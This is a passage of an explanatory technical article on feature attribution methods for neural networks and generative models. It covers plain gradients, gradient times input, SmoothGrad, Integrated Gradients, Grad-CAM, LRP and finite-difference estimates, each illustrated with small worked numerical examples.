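# Gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution methods for generative models

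## What does an attribution score measure?

Attribution methods score how much each part of a model's input contributed to a particular output. They return one number per pixel for a photograph that an image classifier labels "fireboat", or one number per word for a sentence that a language model has just continued. People usually view these numbers as a heat map over the input, called a saliency map. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network that predicts a disease from a scan, where a map of the pixels behind the prediction could help a doctor judge when to trust it. Much of the early work concerned classifiers, but researchers have since applied the methods to models that generate text and images, where it is harder to say what the scores explain.

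An attribution score describes the model, not the world. If blood pressure gets a high score in a network that predicts heart disease, the network's output depends on the blood pressure value it receives. Whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would prevent the disease is a separate, causal question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls confusing attribution with causation a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

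### The model as a function

Attribution methods treat a model as a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. An image is represented as a list of pixel intensities, and a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). A neural network is a chain of simpler functions, called layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

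Most models return many numbers, but an attribution explains only one number, the target score, which is either one of those outputs or computed from them. For a classifier, the target is usually the score of a single class, which can be either the logit or the softmax probability, as *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) points out. The logit is the raw number the network computes for the class. The softmax probability comes from rescaling all the logits so that they are positive and sum to one. The two can behave differently. For example, the probability of "cat" rises when the logit for "dog" falls, even if the logit for "cat" stays the same.

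A backward pass computes the gradient of the target score, which is its derivative with respect to each input. It starts at the output, where the derivative of the target score with respect to itself is 1, and applies the chain rule back through the layers. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the technique, shows that a single pass yields all of these derivatives. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to adjust the network's weights, whereas attribution keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input.

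### Slopes and shares

"How much did this feature matter?" can be a question about sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is how fast the target score changes when the feature changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. An attribution score is the part of the target score, or of its change from some reference value, that is credited to the feature.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between an input's slope and its share of the output with two investments, x1 and x2, that grow in ten years to a capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x2, however much the investor has already put into each. If the investor started with 100,000 dollars in x1 and 1,000 in x2, the final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000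 came from x1 and 10,000 from x2. The shares, which explain where the existing capital came from, therefore rank x1 above x2, the reverse of the ranking by slope, even though the model is linear.

Sensitivities and attribution scores also have different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of methods for geoscience networks, notes that a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while an attribution score is in units of output. Its example is sin(x1) + cos(x2) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, but the sine term contributes 0 to the output and the cosine term contributes 1. Attributing that 1 to x2 depends on an unstated reference value. It requires comparing x2 with a value at which the cosine is 0, such as π/2. If the reference were x2 = 0, the attribution to x2 would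 be 0, because x2 is already 0.

The gap can be just as wide in trained networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that weather scientists use as their standard example of chaos. The forecasts were nearly perfect. Across 500 states of the system, the network's slopes had a signed correlation of between −0.08 and 0.02 with the scores from methods that weight the slope by the input value. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to 0.35 at most. The team also used the known equations to derive slopes and shares. The derived slopes resembled the network's slopes, and the derived shares resembled the input-weighted scores. So the methods disagree more because they measure different things than because one of them is wrong. A system with three variables is much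 simpler than an image generator, but it is one of the few cases in which attribution scores can be checked against known equations.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that one map cannot in general serve both purposes, at least for piecewise-linear functions, a class that includes many neural networks. A linear function of D features has D slopes and one constant, but a saliency map has only D numbers. A map that stays the same wherever the slopes stay the same therefore contains too little information to recover the output. A map that accounts for the output has to change from input to input even where the slopes do not.

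Srinivas and Fleuret's example is a function with slopes 1 and 3 as long as both features are at most 1, and slopes 3 and 1 once both exceed 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the slopes along the path from a reference point (here zero) to the input, gives the scores 10 and 6 at the input (4, 4) but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking flips even though the slopes at the two inputs are identical, which Srinivas and Fleuret find counter-intuitive. It is reasonable as an account of where the output came from, because two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where the second feature has the larger slope.

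These distinctions are hard to see in the field's vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues list attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as terms that authors use synonymously. Sundararajan and colleagues even use "Sensitivity" to name a requirement that gradients can fail: if the input and the reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score.

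### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier takes one input and returns one score per class. An image classifier might take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 150,528 numbers, and return 1,000 class scores. The pixels are the features, and the score of one class is the target. A single forward pass computes the entire output to be explained.

An autoregressive language model takes a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, stresses that each generated token is therefore both an output and an input, so an analyst has to decide whether to give credit to the model's own earlier tokens as well as the prompt.

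A generator with a latent code turns a fairly short vector of random numbers, the code z, into an image or other object in one pass. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a variational autoencoder (VAE) as having an encoder network that maps data to latent codes and a decoder that maps codes back to data, with new codes typically drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. A generative adversarial network (GAN) doesn't need an encoder, because its generator learns by competing with a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In both models, the input features are the coordinates of z, which seldom have an obvious meaning on their own, and the output is every pixel of the image.

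A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. *Generative Models* (2026) presents it as a hierarchical relative of the VAE that decodes gradually instead of in one step, and *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) treats the series of noisy images as its latent variables. In a text-to-image system, a prompt also guides the denoising. The inputs that could receive attribution therefore include the starting noise, the words of the prompt and the intermediate images. The output is the finished image, and the same network may have run dozens of times to produce it.

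### One number or the whole Jacobian

A classifier gives each class a single score to explain, but a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. One solution is to compute a single number from the image, such as the brightness of a region or a separate classifier's score for "smiling", and explain that. Generated text also has to be reduced to a single number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call the functions that do this scalarizers. When the researchers have access to the model's probabilities, they use the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. When the model returns only text, they measure how similar a new answer is to the original one.

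The alternative is to keep all the outputs and work with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Take a miniature generator with two latent coordinates and two pixels:

pixel 1 = z1 · z2

pixel 2 = z1² − z2

At z = (2, 1) the pixels are 2 and 3, and the Jacobian is

| | per unit of z1 | per unit of z2 |
|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 1 | 2 |
| pixel 2 | 4 | −1 |

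Each row is the gradient of one pixel, which one backward pass computes. Each column shows how both pixels respond to one coordinate. According to the z1 column, moving z1 from 2 to 2.01 should raise the pixels by 0.01 and 0.04. The true new values are 2.01 and 3.0401. The small excess in pixel 2 comes from curvature, which first derivatives leave out.

*You Only Linearize Once* (2022) explains that multiplying the Jacobian by a direction in latent space shows how the output changes when the input moves a little in that direction. For a generator with 512 latent coordinates and 786,432 outputs, the full matrix would have more than 400 million entries. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that people rarely need to compute it in practice, because products with single vectors are usually enough.

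Collapsing the outputs into one number can hide effects that partly cancel. In the miniature generator, z2 brightens pixel 1 at a rate of 2 and darkens pixel 2 at a rate of 1. If the target score is the sum of the two pixels, its gradient is (5, 1), which makes z2 seem to have little effect. Adding up absolute values in each column instead gives 5 and 3, which shows z2's influence but discards the direction of its effects. Higgs and colleagues used absolute values in their summary maps and found fine structure that a sum over outputs could have missed. They also found that the discarded signs separated slopes from shares most sharply.

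### Dividing the credit

Shares raise a difficulty that slopes do not, which is what to do when features overlap. A function of two features is enough to show it:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation, the condition in which a signal has reached its limit and more evidence makes no difference. Its example is a small network whose output is the sum of two features, capped at 1. The output is 1 at the input (1, 1), but also at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A film review that contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" may saturate a sentiment classifier in the same way.

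Dividing the output between x1 and x2 requires a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. The obvious baseline here is (0, 0), where f is 0, so the amount to divide is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. Completeness is the property that the attribution scores add up to exactly this difference. It is also called summation-to-delta, efficiency or local accuracy.

Completeness rules out some reasonable answers. One could give each feature 0, because the alarm would have sounded without it, or give each 1, because each was enough to trigger it, but those scores add up to 0 and 2 rather than 1. Completeness fixes only the total, so it still allows a half each, everything for x1, or even 5 and −4. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a further requirement, that features with interchangeable roles and equal values receive equal scores, and only a half each satisfies both. Giving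 up completeness can still make sense, because 0 for each is the useful answer for a building manager who wants to know which detector the alarm could do without.

The baseline deserves as much thought as the rule for splitting the score among inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare using a baseline to the way people blame a cause by imagining its absence. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text, and advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an all-zero image, which matches the background, and for DNA they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. An all-zero baseline is less suitable for the Lorenz-63 system, which never visits that state, so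 scores relative to it don't explain a departure from any typical state.

Sarpong and Commey use the product x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1) to show how much attribution scores depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each feature when the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to x1 and 1 to x2 when the baseline is (1, 0), because only x2 differs between that baseline and the input. In the smoke detector example, a baseline of (1, 0) would leave no credit to divide, because the alarm is already sounding there.

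### Two families and their common choices

Gradient methods compute attribution scores from derivatives, using one or more backward passes, so they need access to the model's internals. Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs, because they modify something, run the model again and record how the target score changes. An early example slides a grey square over a photograph and plots how the probability of the correct class changes. Ancona and colleagues point out that a perturbation method directly measures a feature's effect, whereas a gradient method's result is hard to relate to any actual variation in the output. Neither kind of method guarantees faithfulness, the agreement between the scores and what the model does when the scored features change.

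Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and users of gradient-based and perturbation-based methods face much the same decisions. They have to choose a target score and a reference. Perturbation methods make the choice of reference more explicit, since the user must decide what replaces the removed part of the input, such as grey for a region of an image. Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly sets the reference to all zeros. A plain gradient has no reference, which Shrikumar and colleagues count as a limitation because the gradient then describes the model's behaviour only at the input itself.

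An attribution score also depends on the neighbourhood, or how far from the input the method looks. A gradient covers an infinitesimal distance, while a grey patch makes a much larger change. The patch's size also affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on the same image, the map focused on the main subject only with the bigger patches. Large changes can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data, where the model's output may mean little. For example, if two detectors always went off together in the training data, the model was never trained on inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1).

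The remaining choice is the path the features take from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Unlike in the smoke detector example, both features are needed to raise the output. Raising them together along a straight line attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number throughout. Raising them one at a time and averaging over the two orders attributes a half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented the straight-line method, concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

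## How is a saliency map computed, and what do smoothing and path averaging change?

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the target score with respect to the input, which takes one backward pass to compute. The gradient can be zero for features that clearly matter, and the map of a photograph usually looks speckled. Most later methods address one of these two well-known defects by averaging the gradient over many inputs, multiplying it by the input, or changing the rules of the backward pass.

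### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model that needs no special method. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, w·I + b, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score is approximately

S(I) ≈ w·I + b

where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and the saliency map displays the magnitudes in w. For a colour photograph the steps are:

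1. Run a forward pass and choose the score of one class as the target.
2. Run a backward pass to get the derivative of that score with respect to every red, green and blue value.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the three values at each pixel and draw the result as an image.

A pixel is bright if a very small change to it would change the class score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation program then extended the object by colour, because the map might cover only its most distinctive part. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry failed on 29.9%, but Simonyan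 and colleagues had trained their network only on class labels, without object locations. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is, but it is incomplete.

Whether to take absolute values depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive slope is evidence for the digit and the sign is worth keeping. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, so the sign partly depends on the object's contrast with the background. They found absolute values clearer for photographs. They also advise capping the largest values at about the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

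### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, so for the two investments in the previous section, it gives each one's share of the final capital.

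The multiplication also makes the maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge between black and white in the input shows up in the product even if the slopes have no edge there. A pixel with the value 0 also always gets a score of 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

### Saturation

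Both methods fail on the capped sum from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2). At the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so moving either feature by 0.01 leaves the output at 1. Both slopes are therefore 0, and so are both products. Each method gives both features a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 without them.

*Not Just A Black Box* shows the same failure in a network trained on DNA sequences. The network had to distinguish 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from sequences containing only one of the two patterns. In the example that Shrikumar and colleagues plotted, gradient times input missed GATA, although the label depends on it. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, so it can detect a difference where the gradient is zero.

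Saturation is common because functions used inside networks have flat regions. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, has a slope of zero for negative inputs. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. At p = 0.999 it is about 0.001, which is one reason to explain the logit instead of the probability.

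### Where the speckle comes from

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region of the input space but jumps at the borders between regions. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). Gradient times input is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output there is still close to 0.

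Smilkov and colleagues looked for such jumps in a trained image classifier. They added imperceptible noise to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed markedly relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. The researchers concluded that the gradient at a single point is less meaningful than an average of the gradients around it.

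Depth seems to make the fluctuations worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that the gradients of plain ReLU networks look more like white noise as layers are added, and that skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, greatly reduce the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether the speckle contains meaningful information about the model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the abrupt variations as artefacts of the piecewise-linear structure that are often not meaningful. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that noise in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, meaning parts of its response that change quickly with the input. If so, removing the speckle also removes accurate information about the model. The two views may be compatible, because the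 gradient is correct for infinitesimal changes, but a rapidly varying model may respond quite differently to changes large enough for anyone to notice.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the input, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature.
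3. Compute the gradient of the same target score at each copy.
4. Average the n gradients.

As a formula, with ε₁ to εₙ for the noise vectors,

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still used about 50 copies in 2025, with noise of 5% to 20%. Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps by eye in a random sample of 200 images. They judged the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and saw the largest effect for objects on uniform backgrounds. They had no correct maps to compare with, so they could not tell whether the more readable maps were also more accurate.

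There is a firmer reason to take the average seriously. Define a blurred model whose output at x is the average output of the original model over all noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Shifting x slightly shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the average output changes at the average of the slopes:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Sarpong and Commey note that, under mild conditions on the model f, the signed average of the gradients is the exact gradient of the blurred model. SmoothGrad estimates this gradient by sampling, and other methods can estimate it from the model's outputs alone.

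For the capped sum min(x1 + x2, 1), the gradient at the input (1, 1) is zero, but smoothing gives each feature a small positive score. If independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each feature, the noisy sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. The slope for each feature is 1 when the noisy sum is below the cap of 1, and 0 otherwise. The cap is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of falling below it is about 0.08, and each feature's smoothed score is therefore also about 0.08. With 50 noisy copies, about four would fall below the cap, and the entire score would come from those four.

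SmoothGrad improves on the plain gradient, which was zero, but its scores depend heavily on the noise level. With noise of 1 per feature, each score is 0.24. With noise of 0.2 it is 0.0002, and with 0.1 it is below one trillionth. If the features range from 0 to 1, the usual setting of 10% to 20% of that range would leave the map practically blank. SmoothGrad also still measures a slope and cannot divide up the output, so its scores don't satisfy completeness. At a noise level of 0.5 they add up to 0.16, while the output differs by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

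Noise can also push the copies outside the range of valid inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a separate source of noise and puts its share at up to 12.62%. In the example above, 77% of the noisy copies of (1, 1) have at least one feature outside the range 0 to 1.

### Smoothing as a choice of frequencies

Another small function shows what the blur removes:

r(x1, x2) = 0.1 · sin(20 · x1) + sin(x2)

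The first feature produces a fast ripple that moves the output at most 0.1 from its middle value. The second produces a slow wave ten times as high. At (0, 0), the plain gradient nevertheless ranks the first feature above the second. The table compares the plain gradient with three kinds of average, all with noise of 0.1 per feature.

| | x1 (fast ripple) | x2 (slow wave) |
|---|---|---|
| slope at the input | 2.00 | 1.00 |
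| average slope | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| average absolute slope | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| average squared slope | 2.00 | 0.99 |

The signed average reverses the ranking because the noisy copies fall on both the rising and the falling sides of the ripple, so most of their slopes cancel. Averaging absolute values leaves the ripple ranked first, since absolute values cannot cancel. This illustrates Sarpong and Commey's point that averaging absolute values in SmoothGrad breaks the identity between the average and the blurred model's gradient. An unsigned map of the blurred model therefore requires averaging first and taking absolute values afterwards.

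The same reasoning applies to waves of any frequency. Differentiating a wave sin(kx) multiplies its height by k, so fast waves dominate a plain gradient even when they hardly affect the output. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height by exp(−σ²k²/2), which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. The product of the two factors is largest at k = 1/σ. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the gradient as a high-pass filter, the noise as a low-pass filter, and the combination as a band-pass filter. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the stripes in the picture are.

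On this account, σ determines which frequencies of the model the map shows. In the example above, noise of 0.05 gives scores of 1.21 and 1.00, while noise of 0.1 gives 0.27 and 1.00. The ranking reverses, but each ranking is correct for the model blurred by that amount of noise. Adjusting the noise until the map looks right is therefore risky, because it may only select the frequencies that match what the user expected.

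Mehrpanah and colleagues propose picking the noise level that best matches the model's mix of frequencies, or averaging over many levels, a method they call SpectralLens. They prefer squared gradients, which keep positive and negative slopes from canceling. Their band-pass formula for squared gradients does not hold in general, because the filtering argument is exact only for the signed average. The formula implies that enough noise suppresses any fast ripple, but in the example the average squared slope for x1 is at least 2 at every noise level.

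### Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad averages gradients over a cloud of points around the input. Integrated Gradients averages them along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows in three steps. Let g(α) be the model's output at the point α along the line. Since feature i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the chain rule gives

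g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side one feature at a time gives the sum of the IGᵢ, so the scores add up to the difference in output. This also holds for a ReLU network, as long as the path meets its kinks only at isolated points.

For the capped sum with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both features equal α at point α on the path, so their sum is 2α. Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the sum hits the cap, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 and each feature changes by 1, so each scores 0.5, and together they account for the whole output of 1. The scores are nonzero despite the saturation at the input because half of the path lies below the cap.

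Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, two of the five gradients are 1, so each feature scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With 25 points, each scores 0.48 and the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the true difference and adding points if the two are not close. They usually came within 5% with 20 to 300 points, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. With a single point, placed at the input, and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to gradient times input.

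Completeness lets a user read the attribution scores as amounts. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to both their size and their sign. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the network's score for one molecule and all other pairs −3%. The method also exposed a flaw in a related network. Several atoms had identical attribution scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

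An Integrated Gradients score can have the opposite sign to the local slope. For the one-feature model sin(x) at x = 2, the slope is −0.42 because the curve has passed its peak. The score from a baseline of 0 is 0.91 because the output is higher at x = 2 than at the baseline. Colouring positive and negative scores differently can therefore mislead a viewer who thinks the colours show which way to change a feature.

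### Baselines and paths

A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore gives a black ball a score of zero, as gradient times input does. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives. One is the average training image, which avoids pure black but is a uniform grey for the ImageNet photographs. Another is a blurred copy of the input, which keeps the overall colours and removes the detail. Expected Gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, so that no single image has to represent the absence of a feature.

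Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to contain no signal at all, because an input can score near zero without being neutral. They describe a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the model's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the explanation of an elephant photograph could contain traces of the microscope. For text, they use a vector of zeros. It corresponds to no real word, but it works as a neutral baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

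The baseline also affects each feature's share of the credit, as in the example of the product x1 · x2 in the previous section. If the capped sum starts from (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), there is half as much output to explain, and the straight line reaches the cap after a third of its length. The scores are then 1/6 for x1 and 1/3 for x2, because x2 changes twice as much along the line.

The path also affects the scores, as min(x1, x2) showed. For the capped sum, raising x1 from 0 to 1 before changing x2 assigns the entire output to x1, and the opposite order assigns it all to x2. Completeness cannot determine which path to use, because the chain-rule argument works for any smooth path between the same two points. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal inputs and baselines. Economists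 know the resulting rule as the Aumann-Shapley method for dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants.

In image classifiers, the model's confidence often climbs early along the straight-line path and then levels off, so much of the path crosses a plateau. The slopes there are small and erratic in a real network, rather than exactly zero as in the capped sum, and they accumulate as noise in the map. To reduce this noise, Guided Integrated Gradients moves only the features with the smallest derivatives at each step, though it still requires a baseline.

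*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGMA, a variant of integrated gradients that doesn't use a baseline. SIGMA starts at the input. At each step it compares the model's confidence in the predicted class after a small random change to all pixels and after the opposite change, then moves in whichever direction lowers it. It stops when confidence drops below 1%. At every step it also computes the gradient, rescales it so that its entries add up to the drop in confidence at that step, and adds it to the map. Because the path is random, Henry and colleagues average the results of seven runs.

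SIGMA satisfies completeness only because of the rescaling, which would make even a random map add up correctly. Completeness is therefore weaker evidence here than in Integrated Gradients, where it follows from the path. The rescaling can also go wrong when positive and negative slopes nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. On the capped sum at (1, 1), SIGMA with the published nudge size of 0.5 would never start, since every nudge leaves the output at 1. This should not happen in an image classifier, because a softmax probability is never perfectly flat.

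SIGMA's gains over Integrated Gradients are uneven. Henry and colleagues revealed the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the model's confidence returned. SIGMA scored 0.60 against 0.53 for Integrated Gradients on one convolutional network (higher is better). It led by 0.04 and 0.01 on two others but was slightly behind on a vision transformer, at 0.75 against 0.76. In X-ray images of baggage, the top-scoring pixel fell within the area marked by experts in 58% of SIGMA's maps and 23% of those from Integrated Gradients. For lung scans, the figures were 58% and 94%. Removing the baseline means the user no longer has to choose one, but these results don't show that it gives better maps in general.

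### Changing the backward pass

Some methods leave the input alone and change how the signal travels back through the network. The mildest change is to the backward pass through the ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at units that were off during the forward pass, and guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals. Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps in the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. Discarding negative signals can also hide features that count against the class.

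Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of small images known as feature maps or channels, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the procedure in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of a chosen layer, typically the last convolutional one.
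2. Average the gradient over all positions in each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero.

The result is a smooth, coarse heat map, which software enlarges to the size of the image. If the last layer has 7 by 7 positions and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, there are 49 scores, each for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The map loses detail, but the late layers it is based on carry more information about the class than single pixels do. Because the second step averages the gradients, a channel that supports the class in one corner of the image and counts against it in another can get a weight near zero and disappear from the map. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging and multiplies each position by its own gradient.

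Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends a quantity called relevance back through the network in place of the gradient. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron k then passes its relevance Rₖ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output. Nielsen and colleagues give the common version, which adds a small constant ε to the denominator to absorb some relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory.

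LRP is closer to the gradient than it looks. In a piecewise-linear network whose constant terms are included in the denominator, the activations cancel from one layer to the next, and only the input times the gradient remains. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this equivalence in *Not Just A Black Box*. When the constants are left out, as in the formula above, the scores can depend on how the network is built and not just on what it computes. Consider two networks:

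A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) both output 1. In A, the last unit receives contributions of 3 and −1, so LRP assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. In B, it receives 2 and −1, and LRP assigns those same values as scores. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a defect if attributions depend on how a network is constructed, since two training runs could produce networks that compute the same function in different ways and therefore have different explanations.

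## How can sensitivity be measured without gradients?

A backward pass is not always possible or useful. A company may give customers only a model's outputs, and a decision tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Anyone who can run the model can still change the input and measure how the target score changes. The effect of a tiny change estimates the slope, while the effect of removing a feature is closer to that feature's share of the score.

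### Finite differences

A derivative is the limit of a ratio, and a finite difference stops short of the limit. If eᵢ is a step of one unit in feature i alone, the forward difference is

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

and the central difference is

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / (2h)

Both have a truncation error, because h is not zero. For a single feature, the Taylor expansion is

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′(x) + (h²/2)·f″(x) + (h³/6)·f‴(x) + …

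The forward difference, (f(x+h) − f(x))/h, equals the slope plus an error of about (h/2)·f″(x). In the central difference, the f″ terms cancel, leaving an error of about (h²/6)·f‴(x). Halving h therefore halves the error of the forward difference but quarters the error of the central difference.

Smaller steps increase the rounding error. A computer stores each output to a limited number of digits. If each stored output can be off by ε, the difference between two outputs can be off by 2ε. The forward difference divides this by h, giving an error of up to 2ε/h, and the central difference divides it by 2h, giving up to ε/h.

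Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, add the two errors together. For one feature, the worst cases are

forward: L·h/2 + 2ε/h

central: M·h²/6 + ε/h

where L and M are upper limits on the sizes of the second and third derivatives. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best steps, h = 2√(ε/L) and h = ∛(3ε/M). The table applies these formulas to outputs of about 1, with L = M = 1. It compares ordinary 32-bit numbers with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits.

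| | 32-bit | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| rounding error ε | 0.00000006 | 0.0039 |
| best forward step | 0.0005 | 0.125 |
| worst-case error at that step | 0.0005 | 0.125 |
| best central step | 0.006 | 0.23 |
| worst-case error at that step | 0.00002 | 0.026 |

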